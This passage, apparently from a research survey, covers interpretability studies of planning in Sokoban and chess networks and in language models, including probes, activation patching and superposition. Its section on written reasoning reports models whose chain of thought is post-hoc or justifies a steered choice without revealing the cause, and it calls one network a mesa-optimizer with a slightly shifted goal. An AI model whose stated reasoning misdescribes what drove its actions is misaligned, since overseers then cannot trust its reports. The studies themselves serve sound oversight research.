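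Other levels show why extra time helps. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent avoided this trap in at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three steps of standing still to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. The decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the mouth. This is hard to explain if the network simply recognizes a familiar type of level, since recognition shouldn't take longer for a longer corridor.

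In 200 similar levels, the agent never succeeded without extra time to compute, but it could when the researchers added the forecast that it would step onto the square at the corridor's mouth. The edit supplied the conclusion that the network would otherwise have needed more ticks to reach.

### How the weights build a route

Probes can show that a route exists but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of how a separately trained DRC does this. They didn't need probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

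They tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The routes grow through *kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a row and its target is on square 6. In simplified form, the process is:

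1. The network detects the box and the target, and marks "push right" on square 2 and on square 5, the last square before the target.
2. A forward kernel copies the mark on square 2 to square 3. A backward kernel copies the mark on square 5 to square 4.
3. The two pieces now meet and form a complete route.

Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight. If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative number there. The same kernels then carry the negative number back along the route, which erases the route so another can replace it. When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the box's square, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression in one level, both routes stayed active.

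Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later move in separate long-term channels until the earlier one is over.

The kernels contain part of a transition function, since they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, and their negative values rule out impossible moves. Nobody trained the network to predict where boxes end up or which moves are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks. They also used their account of the first network to get it to solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They did this by multiplying the kernels by 1.4, which made longer routes stable.

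They also describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Its goal differs slightly from the one it was trained on. The training reward deducts a small amount for each step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes, but only because they connect first.

### AI agents repeat the study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI agents could recover the findings of the first Sokoban paper, published a year and a half earlier. Du and Chung gave a team of agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access and didn't receive the paper. Du and Chung had divided the paper's results into 11 findings, and counted a finding as recovered only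 if the agents' report stated it and supported it with evidence.

Over three runs, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They recovered almost all of the findings about probes (99.1%), but fewer about how plans form (63.9%) and about edits (60.5%). They didn't recover the finding that routes grow from both ends.

This modestly supports the original claims. The agents ran their own experiments, so the probe results don't depend on one team's code. But Chung co-wrote both papers, and some of the AI models may have encountered the 2025 paper in training. The test also measured the agents' ability rather than the paper's correctness, so the missing result isn't evidence against the claim that plans grow from both ends. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues read directly from the weights are better evidence for that claim.

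### Squares of future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The search uses the rules of chess, so the complete engine has an explicit model. The experiments remove the search and study only the *policy network*, which receives a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It learned by imitating the engine's search, so training rewarded it for matching the search's results without running that search.

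Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence that the chess network Leela looks ahead, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They chose puzzles that have a single winning line and that Leela solves but a weaker network struggles with. In one puzzle, a player sacrifices a knight on g3 with check, a pawn has to take it, and another piece gives checkmate on h6. Researchers in this area count both sides' moves, so the checkmate is the third move.

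Their main experiment used *activation patching*. They changed one small detail in each position, such as removing a piece, so that the right move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's vector, in one layer, with the corresponding vector from the altered position. If the right move became much less likely, the network must have been using information stored at that square.

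The square with the altered piece mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In the middle layers, the destination of the third move had an unusually large effect. In the example, what the network stores at h6 therefore affects whether it plays the knight to g3.

They also found an *attention head* (a component that moves information between squares) that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Blocking that one connection also had an unusually large effect. Finally, they trained probes that could predict the third move from the network's state.

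In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) measured how much this head matters in different kinds of puzzles. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the example. In those puzzles, patching the head lowered the log-odds of the right move by 0.73, which roughly halves the odds. A probability of 80% would fall to about 66%.

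Cruz also looked for longer lines. The destination of the fifth move had a clear effect in many puzzles, and the same head was again important. Probes could detect the seventh move (the player's fourth), but with low accuracy. The effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares. The fifth move's square mattered a lot when the third and fourth moves went to the same square and the fifth went elsewhere, but hardly at all when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square.

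In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares for one line often led the network to choose the other. This suggests that it evaluates more than one line at once, as a planner should.

### Good lines that the network doesn't play

A network may find a winning line internally but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves.

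In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by nearly the same criteria. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% of them the winning line includes a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

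The look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier tests and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects from patching and blocking. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chooses.

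Leela can contradict itself in this way because its final choice combines several influences. Suppose that a sacrifice wins, and that near the end of the network it has a score of 2.0 while a quiet move has 1.5. The last layer then applies a general preference for safety, because sacrifices usually lose, without finding a flaw in this one. It adds 1.0 to the quiet move and subtracts 0.5 from the sacrifice. The quiet move now leads by 2.5 to 1.5, which gives it a probability of 73% if these are the only two options.

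Such a preference is usually right. Although the last layer spoils some sacrifices, it makes Leela much stronger overall, raising its playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo points.

Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers give increasingly more weight to safe features of a position than to aggressive ones. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This shows that the preference matters, but it is weaker evidence that the network had computed every line. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, so a network pushed towards aggression would find some of them anyway, and an early layer biased towards checks could find the right move by luck. The better evidence for a computed line is that the look-ahead tests still work in these puzzles, and that 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved just before the last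 step of the final layer.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict an agent's behavior from its internal plan. An observer who decoded the winning line would expect a sacrifice, but Leela would play a quiet move.

### Stored moves or imagined positions?

A skeptic could say that these networks store patterns of moves and never simulate a position. For instance, Leela might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g3 is good whenever another piece can reach h6. Patching h6, the third move's square, would break that pattern too, so the square's importance doesn't settle whether Leela looks ahead.

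Some of the chess results count against the idea that the network relies on a collection of separate patterns. The same attention head helps with the third, fifth and seventh moves, and the network can switch to a second line when the first fails. Other results don't look like step-by-step simulation, which would need the opponent's replies. Cruz found that when a reply goes to a square not shared with other moves, patching that square has no significant direct effect. Probes can find some information about the replies, so the network may use them less directly. The strong dependence on which squares the moves share also looks more like a set of specialized methods than one general procedure. Decoding the whole board as it would stand after the third move, including the pawn that has moved to g3, would test for simulation more directly, but none of these experiments does that.

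The evidence for real search is better in Sokoban. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during a level, the network formed a new route around it. It also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels with the agent removed. A network that had only memorized responses to whole boards probably could not do these things. However, when the researchers opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the network sometimes kept to the old one.

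The Sokoban network stores where it will push boxes, with little information about exactly when, so it still does not search through a series of future boards. If it stored its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right, a probe should be able to read the action it will take five steps later. Bush and colleagues tried this for up to ten steps ahead, and the probes did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board.

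This can be enough to avoid the corridor trap. A person might picture the box sealing the entrance, but the network may only have to detect that two forecasts conflict on one square, because the agent has to walk through the mouth of the corridor and a box is about to stop there. Bush and colleagues suspect that the second layer, or the step after it, detects conflicts of this kind. So stored moves can largely replace an imagined position, at least in a game where each push changes only a few squares.

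### Why researchers could find these futures

Both games have a known board, and both networks store separate numbers for each square, so researchers knew where in the network to look for information about a particular square, such as h6. They also knew the rules, so they could tell which routes were possible and build levels and puzzles with exactly one good answer.

The researchers still had to guess what the networks would store. Sokoban offers few candidates, since almost all that matters is where the agent walks and where the boxes go. When Bush and colleagues moved to a small version of Pac-Man, they found little when they probed for the agent's future steps. After some experimenting, they got better results by probing only for the next 16 steps. In Du and Chung's test, other AI research systems recovered at most 19.2% of the Sokoban findings on average, apparently because early on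 they chose unsuitable things to probe for.

Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network. Interpreting an agent that works in a city or on the internet would be harder, because researchers would have no grid to match against its activations.

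## Do language models represent outcomes before they choose?

Language models represent the situation they are reading about, and some represent a word they are about to write. There is much less evidence that they represent the outcome of each action they could take. Small models trained to find paths contain information about correct paths that they don't take. In a much larger general-purpose model, the strictest test so far found no clear sign that the model represented the outcome of the option it rejected, but the test itself may explain that result.

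Suppose someone tells a language model about the delivery robot's morning and asks which route the robot should take, and the model answers "ring road". Before answering, the model could represent the *present state* (a van was in the alley at 9:00), the *words it is about to produce* ("ring road"), or the *outcomes* of both routes (ten minutes by the ring road, perhaps sixteen by the alley). Only a representation of the outcomes would be a world model in the sense used here.

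A claim about outcomes can also be stronger or weaker. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three versions:

- **Content:** the network's activations contain information about a possible future.
- **Process:** the network worked that future out while choosing, for instance by simulating the trip.
- **Causal use:** the information affects the choice.

Probes provide evidence about the content of a model's representations, and activation edits provide evidence about their causal use. The process of considering outcomes before choosing is the hardest to show. Sion takes as an example of such evidence a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded brain cells of rats at a fork in a maze. The position decoded from those cells moved ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along the other. Nobody has reported anything comparable in a language model choosing between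 actions.

### Boards and street maps

The best-known evidence on whether language models represent the present state comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. As *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) recounts, probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, and editing those activations to flip a square changed the moves the model predicted. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes later work in which a simpler, linear probe was enough and researchers found similar representations in networks that play chess or solve mazes.

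These results show that a model can represent the current state and use that representation to produce its output, but they don't show the same for future states. Othello-GPT has to represent the current board to tell which moves are legal, but it can do this without representing the board that would follow each move.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in a model trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. The model gave good directions, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was incoherent. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), the map bore little resemblance to the real one and included streets with physically impossible orientations.

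*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) revisited the question by examining the internals of one of these models, which had been trained on random walks. It found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan and used edits to show that the model navigates by it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a network can have a good map and still use it badly, much as the chess network Leela can find a winning line and play something else. The new result doesn't cover models trained on sensible trips, which may lack data on turns that no sensible driver takes.

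A street map is closer to a world model than a board position, because it specifies where each turn leads. But a network could use its map to find the next turn without representing where the other turns would take it.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model reached that word. Changing the planned word inside the network changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

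*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns this result into a definition with two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" in between whether or not it represented "Austin".

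Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test depends on English grammar. A model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On a similar test with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but didn't choose the verb to match, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

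Hanna and Ameisen then looked for sparse features that represented the planned word, and edited them. Where a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The edits hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

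When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while editing the "accountant" feature, the edit had a much weaker effect on the probability of "an". Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than come from a direct association between "accountant" and "an". Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

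This is planning one word ahead. Couplets require more, and the same models did worse on them. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the stored sound with one from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written with the replaced sound, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often after either line, so the wording of the new line had not prepared for it. In a minority of couplets, the model did have features for a specific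 word a short phrase ahead, such as "night" before "in the night".

### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores the coming rhyme. They studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break before the second line predicted that line's final word much better than a probe one token later.

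They then used activation patching, as in the chess experiments, to test whether the models use this information. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", patched in the state from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One such edit produced "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the rates when they replaced the state in every layer:

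| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information it stores at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copy the rhyme there from the line's last word, "fright", and together they account for most of the effect. The other models take the rhyme directly from "fright". That hardly requires representing the future, because the word is already in the text. The test used only five pairs of lines, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter much.

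### Short horizons in longer text

Planning a whole argument would take more foresight than planning a rhyme. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer at each point in its written reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. With Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit, and 0.94 just after. A second model, trained specifically on such tasks, showed the same jump. The probes could not usefully predict the result from the early activations.

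On general knowledge questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of reasoning. But the predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret these early predictions as reflecting a rough first impression rather than the end of a worked-out plan.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a model's next paragraph from its activations at the paragraph break. Their reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as the text a model writes when given that paragraph's first five tokens. In a test with Gemma-2-9B, the prompt had already named both topics, but the activations showed little sign of the second topic until the break.

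Pochinkov and colleagues count any such readable information as planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan. The same objection applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). In that study, two models listed 60 guesses at the heights of random people, and their activations predicted the number eight tokens later increasingly well as the list grew. The researchers conclude that models follow their plans more closely once they are continuing their own text. But the models always wrote the most likely number, which tends to make lists repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Each fit also used only 69 lists and more than 3,500 activation values, so it could find patterns that aren't there.

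### Correct paths that the model doesn't take

Unlike these experiments, the task in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) involves a rejected option. The researchers trained small transformers to find a path through a network of numbered points, given only a shuffled list of connections. Each puzzle had two correct paths from start to goal and a decoy path, and none of the three shared any intermediate points. They tested whether the model's activations, before it wrote anything, contained more information about the correct path it would not take than about the decoy.

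Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first compressed the activations into a small set of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then measured *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations are no more informative about the unused correct path than about the decoy:

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
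|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models had information about a good option that they then did not choose. On short paths, the activations also contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

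"Unchosen" may be too strong a word for the second path. Both paths were correct, and the measurement covers everything the model computed while reading the puzzle, when it may not have settled on either one. A network that marked every point between start and goal would produce the same ratios without comparing two plans. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also didn't edit the activations, so their evidence concerns what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

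### The option that is left over

Sion looked for representations of rejected outcomes in Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model not trained for the task. Each puzzle, or *world*, offers two actions, A and B. Each action starts a chain of arbitrarily named states that ends in a reward. The model reads the rules and answers with one letter. If it answers A, for example, the test is whether a probe can identify the second state on the B branch from the activations just before the answer.

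Good probe targets were hard to find. Sion first planned to probe for the last state on the rejected branch. In 300 trial worlds, that state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so any method that could identify the smallest number would have passed. The second state on a four-step branch was a better target.

The main test used 293 pairs of worlds that differed in the rejected branch, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both worlds. The probe scored 0.020, while guessing among the six possible names would score about 0.028. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, scored 0.195.

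This negative result is inconclusive because the probe could detect very little. It couldn't even identify states that the prompt names right next to the chosen action. The probe compared activations with a fixed, dictionary-like vector for each name. Sion then built a new probe using the model's own activations at the point where it reads each name. This probe identified the rejected state in both worlds of a pair 68.8% of the time.

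The probe could have identified the rejected state by elimination, because each world has only two second-level states, one on each branch. If those states are Q and S and the chosen path runs through Q, the rejected state must be S. Sion built a decoder that predicted the chosen state and then picked the other one. It scored 0.818, better than the probe's 0.688, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model represented anything about the rejected branch in particular.

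The remedy was to change the worlds. In the new design, the rejected branch forks into two chains of equal length, and only one of them reaches a reward. The paired world swaps them:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | A | A |
| States after the fork on branch B | S and T | S and T |
| State that leads to the reward | S | T |

The lines that differ come after the names S and T in the prompt, so the model's activations for those names are identical in both worlds. A decoder that uses only the names and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in exactly one. A decoder can score above 0.5 only if it uses information about where branch B leads, taken from the activation just before the answer.

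This time Sion also checked that the probe could identify a simple state on the chosen branch. The probe's accuracy was only 0.399 in the first round, so Sion set that round aside and collected more data. In the second round, the probe scored 0.886 on this check and 0.756 on a test of where the chosen branch led. For the rejected branch it scored 0.521, which guessing would match or beat about 18% of the time.

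### Why a null result doesn't show absence

The result rules out only a strong, fairly simple relation between activations and names at the single layer and position that Sion's probe read. The probe could also have missed a weak signal. If the true score were 0.52, even a follow-up with 600 groups of related worlds would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it.

The information may also be elsewhere in the network. When the lines that differ came before the names instead of after them, the score rose to 0.703, so the network holds information about where the rejected branch leads, at least with that ordering. This may only reflect how the network processes the rules, and Sion treats the result as exploratory.

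Another possibility is that the model didn't need the name. Choosing between A and B only requires representing which branch has the higher reward, so a value-equivalent model would be enough. Sion's simpler probes decoded the difference between the two rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. This is weak evidence of a comparison because the rewards are printed in the prompt, but it is the result we would expect if the model compares options by value and discards the rest.

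Even a positive result would not have shown how the network found the right state. It could have worked back from the reward, or summarized the rules as it read them, without simulating a trip along branch B.

### Does written reasoning show what the model weighed?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, often discussing what each option would lead to. This text may not record the outcomes that determined the choice, because sometimes a model has settled on an answer before it starts writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer a *pre-committed answer* and the reasoning that follows it *post-hoc*.

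*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers then added or subtracted a "call a tool" direction in the model's activations. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while an unrelated direction reversed none.

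The written reasoning often changed to fit the edit. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with a tool that could only set the volume, one model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the edit, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100, and its text justified that choice without revealing that the edit had caused it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues don't show that models usually decide before they reason. They kept the edit in place while the model reasoned, so the edit could have affected the decision at any point during the reasoning. The request also makes it fairly obvious whether a suitable tool exists, and a probe that detects this can predict the decision before the model has made one.

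Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how an agent's preferred move changed as it reasoned. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

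The text also influenced the choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the second-best move was correct, the model switched to that move every time when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual choice and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Their targeted activation edits did no better than random ones.

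But a text can affect a model's choice without being a record of what the model considered. The inserted sentence, for example, didn't come from considering outcomes. A model can also know an outcome and fail to act on it. In three examples, the model correctly said, when asked separately, that a direction was blocked, but moved in that direction anyway. Such answers show what a model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considered while choosing.

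The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their tasks demand different amounts of work:

| Task | Model | When the choice becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Before the reasoning starts |
| Move through a grid | gpt-oss-20b | About halfway |
| Count digits, even or odd | Qwen3-32B | After the last digit |

The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models rely more on written reasoning when they can't work out the answer in one step. Without written reasoning, the models in Xu and colleagues' study did little better than chance at the counting task.

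A model's written reasoning can affect its choice and still misdescribe how the choice was made. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured both how well the concepts in a small model's explanations matched its internal features and how much interventions changed its answers. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on four sets of questions. None of these studies compares the outcomes a text mentions for each option with the outcomes the network represents and uses, which is the comparison that matters most here. A model might write at length about a blocked alley that had no effect on its choice, or leave out a risk that did affect it.

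### How far these models are from the strongest systems

The models in these experiments are much less capable than the strongest systems, though the difference in size is hard to state because developers rarely publish parameter counts for their strongest systems. The largest model tested, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024. Most of the others have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the path-finding models have about 125 million, the size of GPT-3 Small. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, was a small and fast model even in 2024. Gemma-4-31B is much more recent, but it got only 48 of 60 two-way choices right when the branches were four steps long.

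Larger models may well plan further ahead. Within the Qwen-3 family, planning improved steadily with size. But size isn't the only factor, since Gemma-3-27B uses its stored rhyme at the line break and a Llama model more than twice as large doesn't. Training may matter as much. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text always receives the correct preceding words, so failing to prepare does little harm to its predictions. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an", and "accountant" still fits. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning helps it more.

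## Why can an accurate model of the future be hard to interpret?

Training a world model for accuracy tests only its outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. Accuracy alone is therefore no reason to expect a representation that people can read. Some representations are easy to interpret once researchers know what to look for. In other cases, the model never stores the scene researchers hope to find, or it uses concepts that people don't have.

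### The same predictions in another code

Suppose the delivery robot's latent state is its position, given as blocks east and north of the depot. The robot is at (2, 1) and the customer's door is at (10, 1). Each block takes one minute to drive and reduces the robot's score by one point, and a delivery adds 20. On this street, a position x blocks east of the depot is therefore worth 20 − (10 − x) = 10 + x.

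A second model rotates these coordinates, so that (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

| | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Effect of driving one block east | add (1, 0) | add (0.6, 0.8) |
| Predicted position | (3, 1) | (1.0, 3.0) |
| Rule for the value | 10 + first number | 10 + 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second |
| Predicted value | 13 | 13 |

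The second model's numbers no longer mean "east" and "north", but it makes the same predictions. The same trick works for any invertible map φ, which is any rule that gives each latent state its own new code and so can be undone. If the original model has an encoder e, dynamics dyn and a value function v, the recoded model uses:

- encoder: φ(e(o))
- dynamics: φ(dyn(φ⁻¹(z), a))
- value: v(φ⁻¹(z))

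At each step of a rollout, φ⁻¹ undoes the φ from the step before. The recoded model therefore predicts the recoded version of every state, assigns it the same value and leads to the same choice of action. A loss that only compares predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets is the same for both models.

A rotation does little harm to interpretability, because a linear probe would find the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and recover the east–west position perfectly. But if φ instead adds the square of the first number to the second, (3, 1) becomes (3, 10). On a grid extending three blocks from the depot in each direction, a linear probe still recovers the east–west position perfectly, but its R² for the north–south position is only 0.25. Anyone who knows the rule can still recover that position exactly by subtracting the square.

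Accuracy alone can't select the readable code, but a trained network may still use a readable one, because training and architecture also favor some codes over others. A network of limited size may be unable to learn dynamics that have to undo a very complicated φ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also points out that the freedom to choose a code differs between parts of a transformer. Researchers can rotate the residual stream, the running vector that the layers read and add to, without changing the computation. Inside a layer's hidden units, however, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which makes the individual numbers meaningful.

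Some planners restrict the code further because they compare distances in it. LeWorldModel, for example, picks the plan whose final predicted embedding is nearest the goal's. Rotation preserves every distance, but the squaring map can change which plan ends nearest the goal. If the goal is the depot, at (0, 0), a plan ending at (2, 0) is closer than one ending at (0, 3). The squaring map moves (2, 0) to (2, 4), which is farther from the depot than (0, 3), so the planner would choose the wrong plan. A planner like this can use axes that a person wouldn't recognize, as long as the distances suit its task.

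### More features than dimensions

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. For example, two numbers can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for a van, (−0.5, 0.87) for a pedestrian and (−0.5, −0.87) for a flood. To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's numbers and adds the results:

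| In the street | Stored numbers | Van reading | Pedestrian reading | Flood reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Van and pedestrian | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer whenever only one feature is present. With two, both readings are half as strong, and with all three, the stored numbers are the same as for an empty street. This trade-off is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. But neither number has a meaning of its own, since the first one rises for a van and falls for a pedestrian or a flood. The overlap also distorts unusual combinations most, and these may be the imagined futures people most want to check.

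Sparse autoencoders can partly undo this mixing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they have recovered millions of features from language models, many of them much clearer than single neurons. The survey still treats superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. There may also be no single correct list of features to recover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can change when researchers retrain the same kind of autoencoder, while the broader subspaces they occupy stay much the same. For example, one run might produce a feature for parked vans, and another might produce separate features for large vehicles and stationary objects.

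### A score or a habit instead of a scene

Both of these problems arise only if the network represents the scene in some form. A value-equivalent model may not, since it can discard whatever doesn't affect its calculations. The delivery robot's value of 12.4 for the alley is correct whether a van blocks the alley on three mornings in ten or every trip takes exactly 7.6 minutes, so no decoder can tell from the value alone which the robot expects. A stored habit of taking the alley contains even less information about what the robot expects.

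AlphaZero may provide a small example of this loss of detail. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) could read concepts about particular pieces slightly less well in the part of the network that calculates a position's value. They suggest that a network doesn't need to preserve such details to produce a single score.

An agent may also represent many futures at once, so no single picture is correct. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether a van is in the alley and whether it is raining, give 1,024 possible futures, and an average of them would match none. Individual rollouts can show coherent scenes, but someone who watches 100 random rollouts has a 37% chance of missing an accident that occurs in 1% of futures. A list of probabilities would be more useful than pictures, but only if someone has thought to include the accident.

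This difficulty should be smaller for agents with many goals, because they need to store more than a single score. However, the theorems about such agents do not establish how they represent this information.

### Concepts that people lack

A model could store a complete future and still represent it using concepts that no person uses. Chess provides evidence both for and against this concern. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and its internal representations.

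Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the 2023 study, looked for what was left over. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, and searched for useful ones in four steps:

1. They took positions on which AlphaZero disagreed about the best move with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines.
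2. They looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step, using as few of the network's numbers as possible.
3. They kept a concept only if it was *teachable*. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrate the concept, and checked whether it then played better in others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
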